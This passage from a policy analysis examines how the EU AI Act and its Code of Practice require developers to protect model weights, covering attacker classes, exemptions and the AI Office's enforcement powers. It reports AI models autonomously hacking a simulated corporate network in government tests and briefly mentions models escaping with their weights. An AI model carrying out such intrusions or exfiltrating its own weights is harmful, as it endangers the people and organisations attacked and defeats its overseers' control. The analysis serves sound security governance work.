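The reporting rules are also lighter for security in another way. A signatory must describe the limitations of its safety measures, such as filters on what a chatbot may answer, but Measure 7.3 doesn't ask for the limitations of its security measures. Companies may be reluctant to write down their own weak points and send them to the AI Office, and a leaked list would help attackers. But this is the information a supervisor would most want. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep records of their key security decisions, and the AI Office can ask for those records.

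The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. A company acting in good faith may deliver it up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must justify accepting the risks but need not describe the security measures. A model could therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office receives details of how its developer protects the weights. Until then, the office would have only the company's Framework, which describes its measures at a high level.

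Signatories must update the report if something, such as a serious incident or near miss, seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months regardless.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove anything that would weaken their security. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework under the Code, shows how little these summaries can reveal. Its security section follows the headings of Appendix 4.2 to 4.5 and mentions encryption, approval by several people, rate limits, staff screening, sandboxes and red-teaming. It also cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits, two common outside checks of a company's general information security. But it doesn't specify which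 attackers the measures should stop or give a RAND level. The version OpenAI gives the AI Office may well do so, but outsiders can't tell how ambitious the company's goal is.

### How a closed model can fall outside Commitment 6

An exemption in Commitment 6 could matter more than the whole appendix. It covers any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is freely available.

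The exemption can take effect quickly. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that gap stays the same and a developer releases the world's best closed model on 1 January 2027, an open-weight model of similar capability would appear around 1 April. The closed model would become exempt once a slightly better open-weight model followed.

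Commitment 6 covers models from developers behind the leaders for even less time. A new model that is two months behind the best closed model at release is covered for about one month, and one that is four months behind is exempt from the day of release. A signatory whose best model is behind the best open-weight model may have no obligations under Commitment 6.

The start of the lifecycle has a similar problem. Under the glossary, such comparisons are between single versions of models. If a half-trained model counts as a version, it will be exempt for much of its training, while it is inferior to the best open-weight model. On that reading, Commitment 6 would protect a model only from when it overtakes the best open-weight model until another open-weight model overtakes it. This would be hard to reconcile with a commitment that is supposed to cover "the entire model lifecycle".

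The open-weight model can also come from any developer in any country. By Raschka's calculation, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Chinese developers, who have not signed the Code, have therefore roughly halved the time that Commitment 6 binds its signatories.

The practical effect is smaller for the leading developers. They always have at least one model ahead of the best open-weight model, often an unreleased one, and they probably keep old and new weights on much the same systems.

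The Code doesn't define "inferior", and a single benchmark score can miss important differences between models. A closed model might be worse than the leading open-weight model at mathematics and coding but better at helping someone make a biological weapon, especially if the open model's developer removed dangerous material from its training data. The closed model would then still be well worth stealing. The Code is more specific about when a signatory can treat a new model as no riskier than an older one. The signatory must show that the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must also allow a safety margin and justify the claim in its Model Report. The exemption from Commitment 6 doesn't expressly require any of this.

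The sensible reading is that a model is inferior only if it is weaker in every capability that creates a systemic risk. The Code supports this reading because it requires signatories to interpret all commitments in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. Given that aim, a company also shouldn't be able to claim the exemption by testing a version without tools such as web browsing, because a thief with the weights can add the tools.

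Official guidance could settle these questions, but there appears to be none so far. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study the Commission published in October 2026, interprets Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist. No similar study of Commitment 6 seems to exist. In a statement that appears on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting had urged the AI Office to give continuing guidance on how to comply and the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. On that schedule, the first review would be due in mid-2027.

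### Does the Act still apply to an exempt model?

The Act's cybersecurity duty almost certainly still applies to models that have fallen behind. Article 55(1)(d) doesn't exempt them, and a voluntary code can't remove a duty that the Act imposes. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, notes that the Code creates no legally binding obligations and offers guidance on existing ones. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is also presumed to remain in the strictest tier, however old it is.

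An exempt provider could reasonably argue that if adequacy depends on the risk, an outdated model needs little protection from theft. The Commission has also confirmed that the Code, with the exemption in its text, is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, so it would be awkward for the Commission to fine a company for relying on the exemption.

This reply works for theft but not for tampering. A better open-weight model doesn't protect people who use an exempt model whose weights someone has secretly altered. So the developer of an exempt model probably still has a reduced duty, with little need to prevent copying but a continuing need to prevent unauthorised changes. A company that dropped all protection as soon as an open-weight model overtook its own would be taking a real legal risk. It would still have to report a theft, because the exemption covers only Commitment 6.

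### Who has signed, and what the others must show

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had reported 26 at the start. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so Commitment 6 applies to it as it does to OpenAI.

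The number of signatories is a poor indicator of how many companies follow the security measures. The chapter's lead drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and many signatories are smaller firms that may have no model in the strictest tier.

Meta still has not signed the Code of Practice, and neither have DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Its signatories are easily confused with those of a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, which does not cover the protection of model weights. According to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, about 190 organisations had signed the second code by August 2026, including Meta but not the Chinese model developers.

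Commitment 6 would demand fairly little of a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. It would apply only until the weights were released, and only if the new model was better than every open-weight model already available. The security measures alone are therefore unlikely to explain why these companies haven't signed. Meta would be in the same position with any model whose weights it publishes, but not with one it keeps closed.

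The Act doesn't prescribe a format for the "alternative adequate means" by which non-signatories must show that they comply. The easiest way would probably be to go through Appendix 4 and explain, measure by measure, what the company does instead, which is close to what a signatory does in its Model Report. The company gives up convenience by not signing. The European Commission promised signatories "streamlined compliance" in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and also describes signing as a way to reduce paperwork and gain legal certainty. A non-signatory has no agreed list to point to, but it also hasn't promised to name the attackers it defends against.

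## How strong an attacker must the protections stop?

Measure 6.1 lets a signatory write its own Security Goal but sets a minimum, which covers "non-state external threats", among others. The glossary of the *Code of Practice* defines these as operations by non-state attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. The attackers spend several months and up to EUR 1 million, and start with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

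The budget is reasonable for a team of this size. Ten people working for six months is five person-years, which at EUR 100,000 a year would use half the budget and leave the rest for tools and computing. This attacker resembles a successful criminal gang more than a lone hacker or an intelligence service.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

The definition closely follows one in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" classes, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND study on protecting training methods, reprints the classes.

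| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time and maximum budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Several months, $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
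| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year, $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, with state resources | Years, $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The Code defines outside attackers much as RAND defines its OC3 category, but with amounts in euros instead of dollars. The Code puts insiders in a separate category and counts only non-state attackers, whereas RAND classifies operations by their resources. A small country's ten-person hacking unit would therefore fall under RAND's OC3 but not under the Code's definition. This makes little practical difference, since protections that stop a criminal gang should usually stop that unit too.

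RAND pairs each class of attacker with a security level, SL1 to SL5. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers. The Code only requires protections "intended" to stop the attackers in the Security Goal, and doesn't specify how reliably they must do so. RAND also estimates what attackers can do in a single operation, but the chance of a breach rises with the number of attempts. If a company's defences stop 95% of operations and 20 gangs each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

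The three highest levels differ in what the defender can still trust:

- At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker may be an employee or know of a software flaw that nobody has reported. Few people have access to the weights, they work through restricted software, and two independent layers of security protect the weights.
- At SL4, the company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. It has four independent layers, and its security team has experience with intelligence agencies.
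- At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving users. Everyone who enters is supervised, hardware and software come only from the company itself or extremely reliable suppliers, and there are eight independent layers.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about how to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they know of never became public, so evidence is scarce.

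The security measures in the Code's Appendix 4 span more than one RAND level. Device identification under 802.1X and searches for unauthorised devices appear in RAND's SL3 list, while confidential computing and integrity tests of staff appear only at SL4. The Code is much weaker than RAND on outside checks. RAND includes mandatory external reviews at SL2 and an elite external red team at SL3. The Code requires an external review only if the company lacks in-house expertise, and it lets employees do the red-teaming. A signatory can therefore aim to stop an OC3 attacker with less outside testing than RAND recommends against an OC2 attacker.

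### How the requirement changed during drafting

The independent experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024 and their second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes security measures in the first draft that resemble those in the final appendix, including protection for weights in storage, in transit and in use. The first draft also mentioned "accredited security reviews", which would have been a stronger outside check than the final Code requires.

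The third draft, of March 2025, required security measures to meet at least RAND's SL3, according to *Take-Aways (AI)*, a summary on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. The summary lists this target as a change from the second draft. LexisNexis (2025) describes a broader shift in the third draft from prescriptive rules to expected results, with key performance indicators removed. A security target fits that approach because it specifies which attackers a company must stop but not how. Industry commenters had asked for this kind of flexibility during the drafting, including in how companies protect stored weights.

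The final Code, published in July 2025, kept RAND's OC3 attacker but dropped the SL3 requirement. It cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance.

The RAND report suggests possible reasons for this last change, though these are inferences. RAND says its lists of measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its SL3 list also includes NIST SP 800-171, a US government security standard, "or equivalent", and future compliance with a US Defense Department certification scheme. A European rulebook that required SL3 would have invited arguments about whether companies had to follow these American rules or only stop the same attackers. The experts' disagreement over the details of SL3 would have made those arguments harder to settle.

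The change hardly affected the minimum outside attacker, but it removed the Code's shared scale for levels of protection. Under the third draft, a company or the AI Office could have described protection against ordinary state operations as one level above the minimum. The final text refers instead to "other expected threat actors", and the most important open question about the Security Goal is whether that phrase includes states.

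### Must a developer plan for state attackers?

The wording of Measure 6.1 gives good reason to think the Security Goal must include state attackers, because they are the main group left once a company has covered non-state outsiders and insiders. The wording could also refer to unusually rich criminals, but it would be strange if the drafters had meant them and not intelligence agencies.

States are also likely to attack a leading developer. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. There are only a few leading AI developers, and their models are increasingly useful to intelligence services. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended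 real systems and building working attacks on them without human help. A hostile agency that stole such a model could use it without OpenAI's safeguards.

In the opening principles of the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least "state of the art", unless a less advanced method conclusively rules out the systemic risk. A company that defends a leading model only against criminals would struggle to show that it has ruled out the risk from theft.

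The Code covers some state attacks even if a signatory's security goal doesn't mention states. Its insider threats include industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and an engineer who copies the weights for a foreign agency is still an insider. Every signatory must therefore plan for such an engineer.

The text also supports leaving the choice to the developer. The drafters described the non-state attacker in detail, including its budget, and gave examples of insiders, but never mentioned state attackers, though they could have copied RAND's definitions of OC4 and OC5. The omission suggests that they did not want to impose the same duty on every signatory, and under Measure 6.1 signatories define the goal themselves.

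Reading the Code to require protection against every state also has a practical problem, because RAND thought such protection impossible in 2024. Taken literally, the requirement might stop the development of the most capable models, and a rule with that effect would probably be explicit. A defender of the stricter reading could correctly answer that the Code already tells companies not to proceed while risks are unacceptable, but the company sets the criteria for acceptable risk.

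METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company could write under the looser reading. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drafted it as an example of the document that signatories must produce. The example sets SL3 as the security goal for a model that could help non-experts make weapons capable of mass casualties, and "SL3 (or higher)" for one that could greatly speed up AI research. METR warned that the example's measures might be insufficient and noted that the Code does not prescribe them. In the November 2025 version, METR added that it did not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

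The stricter reading is more convincing for OC4 attackers and the leading models. "Expected" refers to who is likely to attack, and the cost of stopping them doesn't change that. A frontier company that left intelligence agencies off its list of expected attackers would have to argue that none of them wants its model. A smaller provider whose model is well behind the frontier could make that argument more plausibly.

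OC5, by contrast, covers only the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Outsiders can't know whether a particular model is a target of one, and there may be no way to stop such an attack while the model serves millions of users. The sensible course is for a company to state that it does not expect to stop an OC5 operation and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office could then challenge that explanation, which it couldn't easily do if the goal never mentioned states.

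### What developers have said publicly

In their published frameworks, developers rarely commit to protection against states, and some commit to less than the Code's minimum. These commitments may differ from the Security Goals that developers give the AI Office.

The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which has since been revised, did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Nor did it cover "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who had or could request access to systems that process the weights. The Code, published two months later, gives a senior member of the research team as an example of an insider threat. Anthropic would therefore have needed a security goal that covered more insiders to comply with Measure 6.1.

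Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 used RAND's scale. It recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. Google therefore recommended protection against states, which SL4 provides, for a model that automates AI research but not for one that helps make weapons. SL2 is designed to stop OC2 attackers and, as RAND notes, does not cover insiders. Because Google has signed the Code, its Security Goal for any model that Commitment 6 covers must go further than SL2.

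xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 referred to preventing theft by "a motivated non-state actor". This covers the outside attacker in the Code's minimum, but says nothing about insiders or states.

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had scaled up its security controls to a level appropriate for deploying a model with Astra's capabilities. Measure 6.1 calls for this kind of adjustment, but OpenAI's public summary names no attackers, so it's unclear whether the company had criminals or intelligence agencies in mind.

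### Does the definition still work when attackers use AI?

The Code measures an attacker's strength by number of people, time and money. These measures made sense when a difficult break-in required skilled people who were expensive and hard to find, but AI models can now do much of that work.

The clearest evidence is a test that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published on 1 December 2026. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest to date, and asked OpenAI's models to break in without human help. The network's design had gone through a security review, and the institute had not deliberately planted a route for the attacker to find (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run,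 while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A budget of one million dollars or euros would pay for about 6,000 runs at the median cost.

AI had improved rapidly in the preceding months. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the 32-step attack would take humans 20 hours. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the December result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

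It would be wrong to conclude that anyone with $168 can now steal a frontier model. The conditions of the test favoured the attacker in several ways:

- A setup error gave the models extra starting access. The attacker in the Code's definition starts with none.
- Nobody was defending the network. The Code requires signatories to have software that detects suspicious activity and a team that responds to it.
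- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

The target was also a company network, not a store of model weights protected by encryption, restricted interfaces and limits on output. A thief would have to get past those protections and then copy perhaps terabytes of data without anyone noticing. The $168 doesn't cover that work or the infrastructure needed to attack a real company anonymously.

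A budget for 6,000 runs also does not buy 6,000 independent chances against one developer, because failed attempts would alert the security team, which could close the routes the attacker had tried. The money would achieve more if spent on attacking many companies, or on searching for flaws in copies of widely used software, where the attacker can fail unobserved.

Tests on real products also suggest that AI attackers have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, measured whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. A well-built store of weights might be closer to the Elite challenges than to Zero Energy, though nobody has published a test of one.

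The safeguards are a less lasting obstacle, because an attacker could use an open-weight model, which comes without the developer's filters or monitoring. If the best open-weight models stay only months behind the closed ones in hacking too, attackers will soon have similar capabilities without stealing anything.

The test undermines the assumption that EUR 1 million buys about as much skill as ten professionals have, though it does not show that an attacker with that budget can defeat a frontier developer's security. RAND had already warned against judging state attackers by the price of an attack. For example, a flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has it can use it again for very little. AI gives criminals a similar advantage, since the developer has paid for the training and the attacker pays only to run the model.

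This exposes a problem in the Code's definition, which covers attackers who are comparable to ten professionals, have a budget of up to EUR 1 million, and start with infrastructure but no access. In 2025, a gang with EUR 1 million was roughly as capable as ten professionals. Now a gang with the same budget and a strong AI model might be as capable as 50. Read literally, the definition would not cover that gang because it would be too capable.

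A company could exploit this by continuing to defend only against the equivalent of ten people. But the stronger gang would still be an "other expected threat actor", so the Security Goal should include it. The Code can therefore cover AI attackers, but through its vaguest phrase rather than its numerical definition.

Measure 6.1 also requires signatories to consider "at least" the capabilities of their own models. A company should consider other developers' models too, as the words "at least" allow, because criminals attacking Mistral, for example, would use the best model they could get, whoever had made it.

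Changing the budget in the definition would not help for long. The institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models have since exceeded that trend. At that rate, the length would have grown about twelvefold in the 17 months between the final Code and the December test. A better definition would keep the ten professionals and give them the best AI tools available at the time. It would become more demanding as AI improved, without anyone revising the budget. Signatories could adopt it in their Security Goals now, since the Code's definition is only a minimum.

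## How can the AI Office check, and what can it impose?

A company's Security Goal could include protection against foreign intelligence agencies while a forgotten copy of its model's weights sits on a poorly protected test server. If the company didn't know about the copy, its documents wouldn't reveal it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, the AI Office may monitor whether signatories keep to the Code, so it can ask whether a signatory meets its own Security Goal as well as whether its protection is "adequate".

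### Reports and informal talks

Checks on a signatory normally start with its Model Report. The AI Office can follow up with "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges that the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". The Commission expects these talks to continue and perhaps intensify now that it has formal powers. It may use those powers where talks are not enough.

Talks have some advantages for checking security. An official can ask how many people can decrypt the weights, or how far the last red team got. A company may also admit a weakness in a meeting that it wouldn't put in a report. The Model Report can be a starting point, because the Code, as published on the Future of Life Institute site, requires signatories to outline the new security measures they plan for future models. For example, a company that plans to introduce confidential computing next year is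 probably not using it everywhere today.

However, the company decides how much to reveal in these talks. A company that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have to write a Model Report, although according to the Commission's guidelines it should expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

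The AI Office can also learn of a problem from people outside the company's management, most prominently the 60 independent experts on the scientific panel. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists "provider cybersecurity" among their fields. The members include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

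The panel can send the office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the strictest tier. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to set out the facts and reasons. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of the members must support it. On a full panel, that is at least 31 votes. The Commission may then use its powers, but it doesn't have to.

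Badly guarded weights could probably justify an alert if the model would be dangerous without its safeguards. But most panel members work in academia and can't see inside a developer's network. They can ask the Commission to demand information on their behalf if they substantiate the request. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026, the panel discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission did not list weight theft among the topics, though a model that escapes could take its weights with it.

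Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which include the cybersecurity duty. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to give their names. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the model's provider can read the file when defending itself, so a small company would be complaining openly about a supplier it depends on. The company would also rarely have evidence of poor security, because customers can see the model's interface but not the servers behind it.

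Members of the public have even fewer options. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* excludes Articles 53 to 55, so an independent researcher who found an exposed server could not use it to report a breach of the cybersecurity duty. The researcher could still tell the company, since the Code requires signatories to have a secure channel for such reports.

Employees are in a much better position to notice security failures that an outside expert might never discover. An engineer may know, for example, that colleagues routinely bypass a rule requiring two people to approve access to the weights. In late November 2025, the AI Office launched a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to model providers, including contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower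 Tool* accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is.

Legal protection against retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). It may not help an engineer in San Francisco whose employer and contract are both American. The Code mentions non-retaliation and annual reminders about whistleblower policy, but only as examples of a healthy risk culture. Anonymity may protect such an engineer better.

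### Formal requests for documents

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider has produced under Articles 53 and 55, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. This is broad enough to cover almost any security record, such as a network diagram, a red team's full report or a contract with a data centre. Article 91 also requires the request to state its purpose, set a deadline and indicate the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider remains responsible for the answer even if its lawyers send it. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to decide in advance who will handle such requests and check the accuracy of the replies.

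The main advantage of a formal request over informal talks is the threat of a fine. It's unclear whether the Commission could fine a company just for a misleading remark in a meeting, but it can ask the same question in a formal request and fine the company for a misleading answer.

The AI Office would do well to request evidence that a measure is working. For example, a policy document would show only that the company intends to carry out the Code's six-monthly checks of access permissions. Records of the last two checks, with the names of people who lost access, would be fairly good evidence that the company carried them out.

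The AI Office can't learn everything about a company's security from documents. The company's register of weights lists only the copies it knows about, and the alerts in its logs cover only the attacks that its software detected. The company can therefore be wrong about its own security even if it answers every question honestly.

### What can an evaluation reach?

The next power is the evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then evaluate a model for either of two purposes:

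- to assess the provider's compliance, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after a qualified alert.

To assess compliance, the office therefore has to ask for information before it asks for access. It could reasonably argue that documents are almost never enough to judge security, because a description of access controls doesn't show whether an attacker can get round them.

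Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other software sends questions to a model. The Commission could use it to test whether the model will help someone make a weapon, but would learn almost nothing about who can copy the weights. Source code is more useful for that, since it could show how the company's software decrypts the weights and loads them into memory.

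The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes considerably further and fills in the details of Article 92. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model, and every level of access that the company's employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

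An earlier draft already included access to the weights and hosting infrastructure, as the law firm CMS noted. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, called for "significant improvements" to the draft in its response, *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The final text kept both kinds of access.

How much of a developer's security does this cover?

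Evaluators can ask to log in to the servers that host the model. The regulation doesn't mention entering the data centre, so they may have no way to check the door locks or look for unauthorised devices attached to the servers. "Hosting" may also exclude old backups and the machines used for training. If the developer rents its servers, it can give evaluators only the access its contract allows, because Article 92 binds the model's provider, not the company that owns the servers.

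**Networks.** An evaluator with employee-level access could run a realistic test by starting from an ordinary engineer's account, looking for copies of the weights, and trying to send out a harmless file of similar size to see whether the security team notices. This would simulate an attack by a dishonest employee or a hacker with a stolen employee password. It would not test whether an outsider could get that far, and it's uncertain whether the office could require this test if the company objected.

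**Staff procedures.** Article 92 does not let officials question staff on the spot or watch them work. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" about internal safeguards and procedures, and it can demand written policies under Article 91. Neither would show whether staff follow those procedures in practice, for example by turning away unauthorized visitors.

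There is a good argument for reading the power broadly. Article 92 allows evaluations to assess compliance with the provider's obligations, and the cybersecurity duty expressly covers physical infrastructure. If evaluators couldn't examine that infrastructure, they couldn't assess compliance with part of that duty.

The counterargument is that Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model", not to the company. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a power but can't create a new one, so a provider could challenge a demand that went beyond Article 92. The article probably covers remote access to the systems that hold the weights. Physical entry, or a simulated attack on the company's wider network, probably requires the company's consent.

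The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. It can choose them from a standing list after an open call, from the scientific panel or through public procurement. It must take into account any contracts an expert has had with the provider being evaluated, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This may be awkward for security work, because frontier developers have probably hired the firms that know their defences best. The provider can also object to an expert.

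An evaluation can weaken security, so the Commission must assess experts' information security before appointing them. The AI Office's own security matters too, because it would collect descriptions of several leading developers' defences, which would be valuable to a spy, and companies must normally send these documents digitally.

A more troubling rule in the regulation lets the Commission require a company to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. This is sensible when testing a model's capabilities, because a company that saw the questions could train the model to pass. But security teams use logs to detect theft. In a security evaluation, the office would do better to leave the logs on and check whether they recorded what its experts did.

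### Why can't officials just visit?

The Commission can inspect the premises of very large online platforms and search engines, but the AI Act gives it no equivalent power for general-purpose models. Under Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, officials can enter a company's premises, examine records, question staff and require explanations of its computer systems.

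The Digital Omnibus has now given the AI Office the power to inspect some AI systems, as set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. The power applies to systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on its own model. Systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines also fall under that competence, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

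| | Evaluation (AI Act, Article 92) | Inspection (AI Act, Article 75a) | Inspection (Digital Services Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | General-purpose AI models | AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence | Very large online platforms and search engines |
| Entry to premises | Not mentioned | Yes, within the EU | Yes |
| Questioning staff on the spot | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
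| Access to technology | The model, potentially including weights and hosting infrastructure | The AI system | Computer systems, algorithms and data handling |

An inspection of a chatbot could produce evidence about the model behind it. Article 75a restricts use of the information to "the purpose of this Regulation", which presumably includes enforcing Article 55. So if officials visited a developer's Dublin office because of a chatbot problem and found the model's weights on an unprotected laptop, they could use that evidence to enforce Article 55.

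But the visit would have to concern the chatbot's compliance, so the AI Office couldn't openly use Article 75a to check how a company guards its weights. The grounds for a visit are also fairly narrow until the main high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. And the power covers only the premises "of the operator concerned", which may exclude a data centre that the developer rents.

Copying the Digital Services Act's inspection power would help only partly, because the most advanced developers are mostly American and EU officials can't force their way into a building in California, whatever EU law allows. With that power, they could inspect Mistral in Paris and any European data centre where an American company runs its model. Such a data centre holds a full copy of the weights, and a thief needs only one copy, so inspections limited to the EU would still cover some of the places where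 a theft could happen.

### Can the Commission order a security fix?

Even if an evaluation finds that engineers can copy weights to their personal laptops, the Act makes it surprisingly difficult for the AI Office to order the company to stop this.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
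- (b) implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level
- (c) restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Point (a) covers the paperwork and copyright duties in Article 53 and the duty to appoint an EU representative in Article 54. It omits Article 55, which contains the cybersecurity duty. The omission could be a drafting mistake, but lawmakers did not correct it when they amended the Act in 2026.

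The Commission would therefore have to use point (b), which requires it to carry out an evaluation first. Even if a company admitted in writing that its security was poor, the Commission would still have to show that theft of this particular model threatened large-scale harm. That seems feasible for a leading model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, but harder for one that open-weight models have overtaken.

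Point (c) has no such precondition beyond the general test that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". As written, the Commission could take a model off the market on the basis of documents alone, but it could not order the company to introduce multi-factor authentication. Withdrawal would be a poor remedy, useful mainly as a threat, because the weights would remain on the same badly protected servers.

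A voluntary settlement is probably the most practical option. If a company offers mitigation measures during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. A security commitment could be precise, such as a commitment to move all weights to hardware-protected storage by a certain date. The company would probably agree if the alternative was losing the European market.

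The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission must first make an initial finding of an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It could cite a breach of Article 55 and perhaps require an immediate fix. However, the regulation is based on two provisions of the Act that authorise rules for evaluations and fine proceedings, and neither mentions interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that lawmakers never granted. Disobeying an interim measure is also missing from the list of acts punishable by a fine.

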